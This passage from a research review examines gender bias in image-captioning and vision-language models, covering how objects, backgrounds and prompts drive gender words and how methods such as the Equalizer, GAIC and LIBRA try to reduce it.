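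Sabir and Padró conclude that only gender-specific objects have a strong gender bias, and lipstick is their main example. But lipstick is part of a woman's appearance when she is wearing it and a separate object when it is on a shelf behind her. One could count whatever a person is wearing as evidence about the person and everything else as an object cue. Even then, a model that calls every wearer of a tie a man will be wrong about women in ties. Burns and colleagues allow their model to use clothing such as dresses but say that this may be inappropriate for some applications.

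Moving the line between person and object doesn't remove the problem, because clues to gender appear throughout the image. Meister and colleagues trained classifiers to predict COCO's gender labels from altered photographs. The table gives their AUC scores, where random guessing would score 50%.

| What the classifier received | AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 93.4 |
| The person, on a black background | 92.7 |
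| The background and the person's outline, filled in | 79.6 |
| The person's outline only | 74.8 |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8 |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8 |
| A rectangle showing the person's size and position | 58.0 |

The outline can show long hair or a skirt, so it still partly reflects appearance. The body points show posture. Meister and colleagues found that, among the classifier's most confident guesses, the poses it classified as male were smaller and more active, as in sports, while those it classified as female were larger and standing still. It is hard to say whether posture counts as evidence about the person, because it belongs to the person but here mostly reflects which activities people photographed.

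The two highest scores show that adding the whole background to a picture of the person improved the score by only 0.7 points. This suggests that a model that made full use of the person would gain very little accuracy from objects in most photographs, and would need them mainly when the person is small or hidden. This fits the calculation about the bearded man and the person with a slight build.

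But captioning models don't necessarily make full use of the person. Each classifier also learned from only one altered version, so the one trained on backgrounds could use only the clues they contained. Meister and colleagues make no causal claims about the correlations, and they note that a clue in the dataset need not affect a model trained for another task.

They argue that "gender" is a nearly incoherent idea when a classifier can predict it from a blurred square of colors. The classifier may only be predicting the gender of people who usually hold umbrellas or stand on grass. Even a perfect test of a captioning model on the 80 COCO objects could therefore miss leakage from the rest of the scene.

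### Objects in tests of newer models

In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) looked for clues to gender in four sets of photographs used to test vision-language models. One set, COCO-gender, consists of COCO images with gender labels assigned by people who viewed them. A simple classifier given only a list of detected objects guessed these labels correctly 76.3% of the time, with equal numbers of women and men, where chance is 50%. Accuracy was 60.9% from backgrounds with the person blacked out, 56.3% from coarse color and 51.0% from lighting, which is barely better than chance.

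They then altered the photographs to test whether these features affect the models. They masked 10%, 20% or 30% of the objects at random, or blurred the background, and left the person untouched. In a check on 200 strongly altered images from COCO-gender, people still gave the original gender for 99.6% of the images with masked objects. The design therefore meets half of the requirement for detecting a shortcut, because it changes the surroundings while keeping the person the same.

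The study measured answers to questions about traits, skills and jobs, not the choice of gender word. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions such as "Is this person selfish?" Bias was the share of "yes" answers for men minus the share for women. For LLaVA-OneVision on COCO-gender, bias was originally −1.13 percentage points, meaning a slightly higher share of "yes" answers for women. Masking 10% of the objects changed it to −1.48, which the study reports as a shift of 31%.

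The percentage makes a small change look large. LLaVA-OneVision's score moved from −1.13 to −1.48, a change of about a third of a percentage point. The most dramatic results arise in the same way. Blurring the background slightly moved the same model's score from −1.13 to −3.01, a change of 166% but less than two points. Masking 10% of the objects moved Qwen2-VL's score from 2.80 to 2.25. This 0.55-point change is larger than LLaVA-OneVision's 0.35 points, but it counts as only 20% because the starting score was larger. Hirota and colleagues left out cases that started below half a point, which removes the worst distortions but not these.

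Objects evidently affect the answers, so the changes are not just random noise. Masking objects moved LLaVA-OneVision's score by 31% to 56%, while altering the lighting, which is almost unrelated to gender in COCO-gender, moved it by only 1% to 8%, depending on the strength of the change. When models score close together, even small shifts can reorder the ranking. On another of the four sets, masking objects moved Qwen2-VL from least biased to second most biased of the models compared, although its score never exceeded 1.2 points.

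Hirota and colleagues recommend publishing each bias score with a measure of how much it changes when the surroundings do. They also propose combining the two:

combined score = bias × (1 + α × relative change)

The weight α determines how much stability matters. In the paper's example, a model with a bias of 0.05 and a relative change of 10% is more reliably unbiased than one with a bias of 0.03 and a change of 50%. But with α = 1, the combined scores are 0.055 and 0.045, so the less stable model still appears better. The order reverses only when α is greater than 2. Reporting the bias and relative change separately, along with the absolute change, avoids choosing a weight.

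The tests covered models with seven or eight billion parameters, so larger ones may respond differently. The answers also don't show what these models would write in a caption. A model could give the same answer about selfishness for every man and woman and still write "woman" because there is a cake in the image. It could also base every gender word on the person's face and hair, yet judge the same person better suited to be an accountant when pictured in an office than in a park.

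## What do models say when the person's gender cannot be seen?

The best test for object-driven leakage is a photograph in which nobody can see the person's gender. When a woman is clearly visible, the word "woman" may come from her face or from the handbag beside her. When the figure is faceless, turned away or inside a firefighter's suit, any gender word has to come from the surroundings or from a default. Comparing captions across scenes helps separate these two sources. If a model outputs "man" for every scene, it is using a default, but if it outputs "man" on a building site and "woman" in a salon, it is using the scene.

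Photographs that don't show the person's gender have no correct gender word, so an error rate does not apply to them. Researchers can instead count how often a model's captions state a gender and record which one.

### Clear photographs, for comparison

On clear photographs, recent models rarely get gender wrong. Xiang and colleagues asked six vision-language models to describe 2,130 COCO images in one sentence each. Half of the images show a woman and half a man, always alone, and the set includes only images whose human captions agree with the gender that Dora Zhao and colleagues' annotators saw. Their main measure is a difference between two error rates:

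gap = error rate for men − error rate for women

The table gives error counts, calculated from the published percentages, and gaps in percentage points. A negative gap means more errors about women. A caption without a gender word counts as correct. The last two columns come from a different task, predicting a pronoun.

| Model | Errors, 1,065 men | Errors, 1,065 women | Gap, captions | Gap, pronouns, one person | Gap, pronouns, two people |
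|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 1 | 11 | −0.9 | −2.9 | −8.9 |
| MiniCPM | 5 | 6 | −0.1 | −27.5 | −45.4 |
| Idefics3 | 1 | 19 | −1.7 | −1.4 | −8.1 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.1 | 13.0 | 35.9 |
| InternVL3.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.0 | −4.3 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

Neutral wording accounts for some of the good results. Xiang and colleagues use "reveal rate" to mean the share of captions that state a gender. The rate was only 21% for Phi-3.5, so it had few chances to make a mistake. It was 55% for InternVL3.5, 73% for Idefics3, 77% for Qwen3-VL and 91% for MiniCPM. But Idefics3's error rate for women stays low even without the neutral captions, rising only from 1.8% to 2.2%.

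Four of these five models stated women's gender more often than men's. Idefics3 did so for 82% of the women and 65% of the men, so about two thirds of the people it described in neutral terms were men. This fits an older finding about CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that Wolfe and Caliskan showed that CLIP tends to match white and male faces with the plain label "person" and other faces with labels that state race or gender. If older captioning models show the same pattern, that would help explain why their leakage ratios for men were below 1.

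### Taking away the neutral word

The pronoun task described earlier has no neutral option, because the model's answer is whichever of "his" and "her" it gives a higher probability after words such as "The doctor and". In the two-person version, the sentence goes on to mention another person, such as the doctor's patient, so the model also has to work out which person is the doctor.

MiniCPM and Phi-3.5 were each wrong on 23.8% of the two-person images, but in opposite directions. MiniCPM got 0.8% of the men and 46.2% of the women wrong, a gap of −45.4 points (men's error rate minus women's). Phi-3.5 got 42.1% of the men and 6.2% of the women wrong, a gap of 35.9 points. The other four models had gaps below ten points.

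Phi-3.5 made one error in 2,130 captions, but when it had to choose a gendered word, it chose "her" for two in five men. Neutral captions can therefore hide a model's default, and that default isn't always male. The people in these photographs are visible, though, so some of the errors probably come from the model confusing the two people.

### What example captions do to the gender word

Users often put a few sample images and captions in the prompt to show a model what they want. Xiang and colleagues did this with up to eight examples, which showed only men, only women or an equal number of each. They repeated each test with five random selections of examples. Every sample caption contained a gender word.

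With the examples, Phi-3.5's reveal rate rose from 21% to about 90%, presumably because it copied their style. Its errors also shifted toward the gender shown in the examples. After eight examples of men, it got 2.3% of the women and 0.4% of the men wrong. After eight examples of women, it got 0.8% of the women and 2.9% of the men wrong. Most of the other models shifted less, and Qwen3-VL's captions hardly changed.

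Qwen3-VL's pronouns, however, changed a great deal. In the two-person images, it at first used the wrong pronoun for 18% of the men and 15% of the women. With eight examples of men in the prompt, it got fewer than 1% of the men and 65% of the women wrong. With eight examples of women, it got 44% of the men and 2% of the women wrong. A model's preference for one gender therefore depends partly on the prompt, even when the person is visible.

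Mixing men and women in the examples didn't reliably cancel the effect. With four examples of men and four of women, in alternation, Qwen-VL got the gender wrong for 53% of the women, compared with 20% when it had no examples. Choosing the examples most similar to the test image didn't help either, because the pool contained twice as many men as women. When the questions did not require a gender word, the gender of the people in the examples made almost no difference.

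### Faceless figures in 15 occupations

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, tested models on images that hid the person's gender. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate pictures of faceless or obscured figures at work in 15 occupations, 60 for each. One person checked every picture and discarded those with visible signs of gender. The researchers then gave four open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, two prompts. The first was "Describe what this person is doing", and the second asked for a one-word guess at whether the person was male or female.

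With the first prompt, Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5 almost never stated a gender and wrote sentences such as "the person is arranging flowers". The older model that Bhargava tested used a gender word for about half of the images that most annotators had described neutrally, and five out of six of those words were male.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues credit the neutral answers to alignment training, which teaches a model to give answers people approve of. The prompt may also have helped, because it contains the phrase "this person", which a model can repeat. Xiang and colleagues' prompt has no such phrase, and a later Qwen model stated a gender in 77% of its captions, although these were for people whose gender was clear. A fairer test of captioning would use the same instruction to describe the image whether the person's gender is clear or hidden.

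LLaVA was the exception. Averaged over the 15 occupations, it described the figure as male in about 21% of its answers and as female in about 3%. It wrote male words for 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the maids and cleaners, but for none of the chefs or scientists.

### When the model has to guess

The second prompt produced mostly male answers. The table shows the percentage of "male" guesses for 11 of the 15 occupations, along with women's share of the US workforce in each.

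| Occupation | Women in the US workforce (%) | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pilot | 7 | 63 | 58 | 88 | 88 |
| Chef | 26 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Florist | 66 | 85 | 83 | 88 | 82 |
| Waiter | 70 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Maid or cleaner | 86 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Nurse | 87 | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92 | 88 | 88 | 97 | 92 |
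| Babysitter | 93 | 72 | 72 | 97 | 83 |
| Preschool teacher | 97 | 40 | 47 | 73 | 53 |
| Makeup artist | 98 | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

Across all 15 occupations and four models, 80% of the guesses were "male". If the guesses had matched the workforce, 42% would have been. Makeup artist was the only occupation for which all four models mostly guessed "female". For nurses, three models mostly guessed "female", but LLaVA mostly guessed "male". No model guessed "female" for most of the figures in any occupation with a male majority.

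The scene still matters, because the share of male guesses falls from 100% for firefighters to between 12% and 40% for makeup artists. But stereotypes about who does the job don't fully predict the guesses. Hairdressers and makeup artists are both more than 90% female and may work in the same salon, yet the models guessed "male" for most of the hairdressers and only a minority of the makeup artists. The pilot workforce is nearly as male as the firefighter workforce, but the models guessed "female" much more often for pilots. Something else in the pictures must affect the guess, perhaps the uniform, the tools or the outline of the figure.

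All four models described every chef and nearly every waiter as male. A male default can therefore override a setting that people associate with women, and food or a kitchen doesn't always lead a model to write "woman". However, a restaurant kitchen with a figure in chef's whites is a different cue from a kitchen at home, and the study didn't include a home cook.

The percentages may make the preference look stronger than it is, because a model that always outputs the more likely word will output "male" for every hairdresser whether that word's probability is 55% or 99%. Comparing the probabilities of the two words, as in the pronoun task, would show how strong the preference is.

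Word order could also contribute, because the prompt offers "male" before "female" and a preference for the first option would look like a male default. The answers for makeup artists show that such a preference can't decide every case. Running the prompt in both orders would measure its effect.

### A guess is not a caption

LLaVA's forced guesses about the gender of hairdressers differed sharply from its free descriptions. When it described the figures freely, it used female words for 27% of the hairdressers and male words for 8%. When it had to guess, it answered "male" for 97% of the same pictures. Because the free descriptions leaned female, the forced guess did not simply reveal an unstated preference. The two prompts leaned the same way for most other occupations, but the hairdresser results show that the table can't be relied on to predict captions.

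Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe the forced prompt as a controlled probe, not as something people would use in practice. Some real uses are similar, though. A form with two boxes for gender and translation into a language whose grammar requires a gender both rule out a neutral answer, whereas a request for a caption allows one.

They also asked Qwen2-VL to list the visible cues before guessing. For a construction worker, the output included a high-visibility jacket and a drill, and the guess was "male". For a florist, the output stated that flower shops are typically associated with women and that the job is not specific to a gender, but the guess was again "male". The florist result is consistent with a default to "male" that outweighs the stereotype, but it is weak evidence for one because the reasons in a model's output may not be the ones that produced its answer.

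### A female association that fades

To find out whether the models had registered the female stereotype at all, Marin-Llobet and colleagues measured associations inside the network. The vectors for the image patches pass through a series of layers, and at each layer the score works as follows:

1. It converts a patch's vector into the form the model uses for words.
2. From a list of gender words, half female and half male, it finds the 20 that are closest to the patch.
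3. It counts 1 for each female word and −1 for each male word and takes the average. With 14 female words and 6 male ones, the patch scores (14 − 6) / 20 = 0.4.
4. It averages the 5% of patches with the strongest scores in either direction.

Positive scores lean female and negative scores lean male. When the researchers shuffled the genders of the words on the list, the signal shrank by 98%, so the score depends on what the words mean.

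The scores for firefighters and construction workers leaned male from the first layers to the last. The scores for nurses and makeup artists leaned female throughout, peaking about three quarters of the way through the network. Scores for florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers also leaned female in the middle layers, but then fell sharply and sometimes ended on the male side. For these three occupations, most of the guesses, pooled across the models, were "male". No occupation had a male association inside the network but mostly female guesses.

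Alignment training doesn't seem to have created this pattern, because a version of Qwen2-VL without that training showed the same fading, though more mildly. The words alone don't produce it either. When the model received only the names of female-stereotyped occupations as text, the female association grew towards the last layers.

Two further experiments changed the associations directly. In the first, the researchers removed a gender component from the image patches in a middle layer of Qwen2-VL. The share of nurses it guessed to be female fell from 65% to 30%, and the share of preschool teachers from 60% to 40%. The share of librarians fell from 50% to 40%, but with 20 pictures per occupation, that is a difference of two pictures. In the second, they added a female component for three occupations whose workers the model had mostly guessed to be male, and female guesses rose from about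 22% to 100%. A random change of the same size had almost no effect.

These experiments are good evidence that the middle layers influence the guess, but they don't establish that the later fading causes the male answers. A model of this kind computes its answer from the text positions, which draw on the image patches layer by layer. By the last layers, the text positions may already contain the image information used for the answer, so later changes to the patches may not matter. Adding the female component in the late layers had no effect, which is consistent with this explanation. But the vectors are larger there, so the same addition was also a relatively smaller change, as Marin-Llobet and colleagues point out.

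It is also unclear which part of the picture produces the female association. In ten pictures without people, the average score was almost zero, and an empty kitchen gave nearly no signal until the researchers added a man or a woman. If the objects in a florist's shop produced the association by themselves, an empty scene would probably show some of it. The model may associate the figure with women only after combining it with the scene, or the association may come from the figure's clothes.

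### Pink scrubs and pink hats

The color test supports the second possibility. Marin-Llobet and colleagues took pictures of nurses and construction workers whose gender was hidden and changed the color of one piece of clothing, keeping the pose and setting the same. Nurses in pink scrubs had more than twice the female score of nurses in blue ones. A pink hat cut the construction workers' male score by about half, but the score still leaned male.

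Keeping the person the same makes this a suitable controlled test for a shortcut. Pink scrubs are weak evidence of the wearer's gender when a hospital chooses the color. But the test measured only the score at an early layer of one model, Qwen2-VL. It did not measure whether a pink hat changes a "male" guess to "female" or puts "woman" in a caption. Every model had guessed that the construction workers were male every time, so even half the signal might have been enough to keep that guess.

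### Are the figures really neutral?

The results so far depend on the figures in the generated pictures giving no evidence of gender. Only one annotator checked them, and a figure without a face can still have broad shoulders, large hands or a flat chest. If Gemini tends to draw faceless hairdressers with a male build, the models may have been correctly inferring gender from the body. The best check would be to ask a group of people the same forced question about the same pictures. If they also guessed "male" for nine hairdressers in ten, either the pictures contain clues or people share the models' default, and their comments might show which. Workforce statistics can't show whether the pictures contain clues, because they describe the occupation rather than the pictured figure.

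Marin-Llobet and colleagues repeated part of the study with real photographs, ten of construction workers and ten of nurses. The internal scores rose and fell across the layers in much the same way as for the generated pictures, with a correlation of 0.90 for construction workers and 0.64 for nurses. The correlation for nurses could be due to chance, and the nurse photographs included doctors. The choice of occupations is a bigger limitation. For construction workers, the default and the stereotype are both male, and three of the four models guessed "female" for most nurses. The more surprising result, that models guess "male" for hairdressers and babysitters, is based only on generated pictures.

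It is unclear why the default is male. Training data with more men would be the simplest explanation, and COCO's surplus of men gave older captioning models a similar default. Marin-Llobet and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the default, because it also appears for occupations in which the data are probably not mostly male. They point instead to people's well-documented tendency to imagine a generic person as a man. The two explanations overlap, since a model could learn this tendency from text and captions written by people who have it. Phi-3.5's preference for "her" counts against either explanation as a general rule, though it appeared in a different task and with visible people.

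### Neutral words that suggest a gender

A model that avoids "man" and "woman" may still describe the person's hair or build. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) tested whether readers see such phrases as neutral. They collected 316 descriptions of appearance, such as "short hair", and asked 304 people in the United States how likely someone would be to use each one for a woman, a man or a non-binary person. Each participant rated a given phrase for only one of the three, which kept them from comparing the genders directly. Participants associated 53% of the phrases significantly more strongly with one gender than with the others.

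The proportion depends on where the phrases come from. Among phrases that people supplied for the study, those strongly associated with women were usually weakly associated with men (a correlation of −0.61). Among phrases from novels, the two associations tended to rise together (0.27). Wan and colleagues presented the phrases without an image or surrounding sentence, so the ratings don't show how often a reader of a whole caption would infer a gender.

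Still, the result is a reason for caution about the reveal rate, which counts a caption as neutral if it contains no word from a fixed list. "A person with a chiseled jawline" would count as neutral, although many readers would probably picture a man. For a faceless figure, the model would also have had to invent the jawline.

### Larger and newer models

No published study appears to have counted the gender words that the leading commercial models of late 2026 use in captions for pictures where the person's gender is hidden. Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested four small models, the newest from early 2025. Larger models may detect more often that gender isn't visible, but they may also have learned the same default more thoroughly.

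*VisBias* (2025) provides the nearest evidence from commercial models. It had GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro describe images of people, then looked for the words that distinguished the descriptions of each group. For women, "her", "she" and "woman" ranked at or near the top for all three models, ahead of words for clothes and hair. The models therefore stated gender in ordinary descriptions, but the comparison didn't cover pictures that hide the person's gender, so it doesn't show what the models would have written about those.

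## Can a captioning model be trained to rely on the person?

Ordinary training rewards a captioning model for predicting the annotators' gender word, whether the evidence comes from the person or from the surroundings, such as a kitchen. Burns and colleagues' method, the Equalizer, makes the source of the evidence matter by adding two penalties, or losses, to the usual one. It needs an outline of the person in every training image, which COCO provides.

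### The Equalizer's two losses

The Appearance Confusion Loss uses a copy of the image, I′, in which a flat patch of the image's average color covers the person. With the person hidden, "woman" and "man" should be equally probable, so the loss is the difference between them:

confusion loss = |p(woman | I′, earlier words) − p(man | I′, earlier words)|

The Confident Loss uses the original image, I. If the annotator wrote "woman", the loss is:

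confident loss = p(man | I, earlier words) / [p(woman | I, earlier words) + ε]

If the annotator wrote "man", the two probabilities change places. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. Both losses apply only where the human caption has a gender word. The total is:

total loss = caption loss + 10 × confusion loss + confident loss

The caption loss is the ordinary penalty for giving the annotators' words a low probability. It also applies to the image copies with the person hidden, except at the gender word, so the model learns to mention a dog or a frisbee without relying on the person's gender.

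Suppose an annotator described a photograph as "a woman preparing food". The first row below uses the probabilities from the example by Burns and colleagues, and the probabilities in the other rows are invented.

| Image | p(woman) | p(man) | p(person) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman visible | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | confident: 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Woman visible | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.65 | confident: 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4 |
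| Woman visible | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | confident: 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Woman hidden | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | confusion: 0.3, counted ten times |
| Woman hidden | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | confusion: 0 |
| Woman hidden | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | confusion: 0 |

The first two rows have the same confident loss, although the model would write "woman" in one case and "person" in the other. The confident loss penalizes favoring the wrong gender but not choosing a neutral word. The last row shows that the confusion loss can be zero even when "person" has zero probability, so a model could minimize this loss and still write a gender word for someone it can't see.

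### What the Equalizer changed

Burns and colleagues compared the Equalizer with the same network trained on the same images without the new losses. They also tried training the network on equal numbers of women and men, and multiplying the ordinary penalty for gender words by ten. The last four columns give percentages for the test set that keeps COCO's surplus of men.

| Training | Error, mostly men (%) | Error, balanced set (%) | Women called men | Men called women | Women described neutrally | Men described neutrally |
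|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.83 | 19.30 | 34.1 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 20.7 |
| Equal numbers | 12.85 | 18.30 | 33.8 | 4.4 | 18.5 | 19.7 |
| Heavier penalty | 13.56 | 16.30 | 29.8 | 7.0 | 9.6 | 5.2 |
| Confusion loss only | 9.62 | 13.90 | 24.8 | 3.5 | 29.1 | 35.4 |
| Confident loss only | 7.57 | 10.10 | 16.0 | 4.2 | 27.8 | 28.3 |
| Equalizer (both) | 7.02 | 8.10 | 13.0 | 4.6 | 29.6 | 36.4 |

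The ratio of "woman" captions to "man" captions also moved closer to the ratio in the human captions. On the set with mostly men, the difference fell from about 0.15 to 0.03, and on the balanced set from 0.51 to 0.13.

Some of the improvement comes from captions that avoid stating a gender. The Equalizer's captions gave the correct gender for only 59% of the men, down from 75%, and described most of the other men neutrally. But neutral wording doesn't explain the result for women, because even among captions of women that state a gender, the share with the wrong one fell from 42% to 18%.

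Most of the gain came from the confident loss, which does not restrict where the evidence comes from, so the lower error rate alone doesn't establish that the model relied more on the person. The heat maps are better evidence. When Burns and colleagues covered one cell of the image at a time, the most influential point was on the person in 51.1% of photographs of men, up from 40.4%. With Grad-CAM, the figure rose from 34.3% to 45.2%. The Equalizer shifted the model towards the person, but in about half of these photographs the most influential point was still elsewhere.

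The Equalizer also defaulted to "man" less often, but it still favored male words. With the people hidden, it wrote male words 1.98 times as often as female ones, compared with more than 3.45 times for the ordinary model. The error rate fell from 27.7% to 18.1% in kitchen scenes but rose from 7.2% to 11.3% in baseball scenes. That rise could be a good sign, because inferring "man" from a bat was usually correct, and a model that stops doing so loses some correct answers.

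Caption quality fell slightly, from 25.2 to 24.3 on METEOR, which measures similarity to the human captions. Burns and colleagues suspect that METEOR penalizes "person" where annotators used a gendered word.

### Fewer wrong genders, more stereotyped details

The Equalizer reduces object-driven leakage, but *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* reports that it increases classifier leakage, measured by LIC. The Equalizer made fewer gender errors than NIC+, the same model without the new losses (7.7%, down from 12.9%), but had a higher LIC (11.8, up from 7.2). LIC also rose with both versions of the BERT classifier, from 1.8 to 7.3 and from 5.4 to 8.6. Hirota and colleagues repeated the comparison a year later and again found fewer errors (7.8%, down from 14.6%) and a higher LIC (6.8, up from 1.4).

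The 2022 study's proposed explanation is that pushing the model to get gender right also leads it to add words strongly associated with that gender, even when the image doesn't support them. One of the later examples shows a person beside a baby elephant. The original model wrote "man", and the Equalizer changed the caption to "a woman in a bikini standing next to a dog".

Part of the rise could occur even if the model were no more likely to pair certain details with each gender word. Suppose a model adds "in a dress" to 40% of captions about a "woman" and to none about a "man". It captions images of 100 women and 100 men, using "man" for 35 of the women and "woman" for 5 of the men. The dress then appears in 26 captions of women and 2 of men. If training cuts the errors about women to 15, the dress appears in 34 captions of women and still 2 of men. The classifier can now identify more women,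 although the model is no more likely to add "in a dress" after "woman".

Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because OSCAR made far fewer gender errors than the Equalizer and also had a lower LIC. Whatever the explanation, more women end up with a stereotyped description. A team that tracked only gender errors would have adopted the Equalizer without seeing its LIC, which alone would have led them to reject it.

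A third measure, how far captions shift gender words towards the gender already associated with an object, worsened from 2.08 to 3.05 points. NIC+ may have scored low because it called so many women men, which weakens the link between women and any object. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat the error rate as a direct measure of object-driven leakage.

### Why not balance the data or remove the cues?

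Training on equal numbers of women and men hardly helped in tests by Burns and colleagues. Tang and colleagues got a similar result when they fine-tuned a model on 4,000 images of each gender. The share of women the model called men fell only from 25.1% to 24.3%, while the share of men it called women rose from 4.4% to 7.4%.

Equalizing the total numbers of men and women doesn't equalize how often each appears with a given object. Even if each object were balanced separately, some combinations of objects would still point to one gender, as would unlabeled features, like those in the earlier tests on COCO. Just ten objects can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations.

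Removing the cues can also remove objects that the caption should mention. Bhargava criticizes an earlier method for erasing gender from a model's image features because it also erased things like a pink bag. A captioning model trained that way would be less likely to guess "woman" from the bag, but also less able to mention the bag.

### Separating gender from the rest of the caption

Bhargava's own solution leaves the objects in place and takes gender out of the captioning task. It has three steps:

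1. Replace the gender words in COCO's captions with neutral ones, such as "person" for "woman" and "youngster" for "boy", and train a captioning model on the result.
2. Train a separate classifier to label a person as male, female or indeterminate from a crop that shows only that person.
3. Put the classifier's answer into the neutral caption, so that "a person riding a bike" becomes "a woman riding a bike" or stays as it is.

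An object outside the crop can't affect the gender word, and the gender word can't affect the rest of the caption, which is already written. The crop can still include whatever the person is wearing or holding. Bhargava tried a rectangular crop and one that followed the body's outline. They were almost equally accurate overall (80.1% and 79.6%), so the surroundings inside the rectangle seem to have added little to the accuracy.

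The rectangular version identified 83.3% of the women, compared with 66.3% for an ordinary captioning model. The share of women called men fell from 24% to 12%, while the share of men called women rose from 4% to 6%. The classifier still assigned a gender to 70 of the 134 images that most annotators had described neutrally, compared with 66 for the ordinary model. The classifier's training labels were based on annotators' captions, so it may have learned some of their guesses.

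Caption quality hardly changed on the full test set, where CIDEr fell from 90.2 to 89.3. On a small set of images that reverse the usual pairings, such as women on snowboards, CIDEr rose from 76.8 to 84.2 for women and from 70.5 to 82.7 for men. The gain remained when Bhargava replaced the gender words in both models' captions with neutral ones, so the rest of the captions had improved as well.

Bhargava designed the method to reduce both object-driven leakage and the gender word's influence on the rest of the caption, but did not measure classifier leakage. The captioning model can still base stereotyped details on the person's appearance. The tests used COCO's hand-drawn person outlines and boxes, but a working system would have to find the people itself. In a photograph of several people, it would also have to work out which one the caption describes.

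### Guiding the model's attention

Tang and colleagues designed GAIC to provide the benefits of the Equalizer without requiring an outline for every training image. GAIC starts with the attention weights a model produces as it writes a gender word. It removes the most heavily weighted regions from the image, then trains the model to caption what is left, with "person" as the correct answer instead of "woman" or "man".

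If the attention was on the woman, removing that region leaves her laptop in the image, and the model can easily produce "a person using a laptop". If the attention was on the laptop, removing it makes the model likely to leave the laptop out of the caption, and the loss is high. Training therefore pushes the attention away from things the caption must mention. The penalty probably works less well for cues that annotators rarely mention, such as the color of the grass, because removing them does little harm to the caption.

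A second version, GAIC-es, also penalizes attention outside the person's outline and needs outlines for only 10% of the training images. "Outline penalty alone" in the table uses those outlines without the removal step. The results are for the set in which each object is balanced between women and men.

| Training | Women called men (%) | Men called women (%) | Attention on the person (%) | CIDEr |
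|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1 | 4.4 | 23.4 | 95.1 |
| Outline penalty alone | 21.1 | 8.6 | 29.0 | 92.0 |
| GAIC | 16.9 | 4.2 | 25.6 | 93.7 |
| GAIC-es | 13.1 | 4.0 | 30.1 | 94.6 |

Unlike the Equalizer, GAIC improved without using more gender-neutral words. It used slightly fewer of them for women and many fewer for men, and it stated the correct gender more often for both. Caption quality fell slightly.

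It is less clear whether the model improved because it attended more to the person. GAIC cut errors about women by a third but moved only about two percentage points of attention onto people. The outline penalty alone moved more attention but helped less. The extra practice in writing neutral captions may explain some of GAIC's success. Tang and colleagues did not report LIC, so we don't know whether the method makes the rest of the caption more stereotyped.

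### Repairing captions afterwards

LIBRA, the method Hirota and colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves the captioning model alone and rewrites its captions. Like Bhargava's method, it is meant to reduce both directions of influence. Since no one had a collection of biased captions paired with corrected ones, they made one by damaging human captions in three ways:

- **Swapping the gender.** A classifier guesses gender from a human caption with its gender word hidden. If the guess is wrong, as it might be for a woman in a tie, a program swaps the gender word to match the stereotype.
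- **Changing the details.** T5, a language model that fills in hidden words, replaces about 15% of the other words. The program keeps the new caption only if it makes gender clearly easier to guess.
- **Doing both.** T5 changes the details, and the program then swaps the gender word if it conflicts with the rest of the caption.

A second model receives the image and a damaged caption, and learns to restore the original. The final version of LIBRA trained on 114,568 damaged captions of the last two kinds. After training, the second model rewrites the output of any captioning model.

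| Captions by | Wrong gender (%), before → after | LIC, before → after | CIDEr, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 23.6 → 5.7 | 0.5 → −0.3 | 58.3 → 72.0 |
| SAT | 9.1 → 3.9 | −0.3 → −1.4 | 94.6 → 95.9 |
| FC | 10.3 → 4.3 | 2.9 → −0.2 | 94.2 → 95.9 |
| Att2in | 5.4 → 4.6 | 1.1 → −0.3 | 102.8 → 101.7 |
| UpDn | 5.6 → 4.5 | 4.7 → 1.5 | 115.1 → 110.1 |
| Transformer | 6.9 → 5.0 | 5.4 → 2.3 | 101.5 → 98.7 |
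| OSCAR | 3.0 → 4.6 | 2.4 → 0.3 | 119.8 → 113.1 |
| ClipCap | 5.6 → 4.5 | 1.1 → −1.5 | 103.7 → 100.6 |
| GRIT | 3.5 → 4.1 | 3.1 → 0.7 | 123.3 → 116.8 |

LIC fell for all nine models. (The starting values are mostly lower than those given earlier, probably because the classifier here was BERT. Three match the 2022 study's BERT results exactly.) Applied to NIC+, LIBRA had an error rate of 5.1% and a LIC of 0.4, both better than the Equalizer's.

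LIBRA's repairs reduced gender errors for seven models and increased them for the two most accurate, OSCAR and GRIT. All nine then had error rates between 3.9% and 5.7%, which suggests that LIBRA's choice of gender depends little on the original caption. Hirota and colleagues attribute many of the new errors to images with too little evidence of gender. In their example, OSCAR wrote "man" for an indistinct skateboarder, perhaps because of the skateboard, and this matched the label. LIBRA replaced this stereotyped guess with another guess, "girl".

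LIBRA raised CIDEr for the three weakest models and lowered it for the other six. Some of the lower scores may not reflect worse captions. When LIBRA changed "a man standing" to "a man posing" in front of a truck, BLEU-4, a score for matching word sequences, fell from 79.6 to 47.5. Both captions fit the photograph, but annotators tend to write "posing" for women, so the caption that followed this habit scored higher. CLIPScore, which compares the caption with the image instead of with human captions, rose for six models and fell slightly for three.

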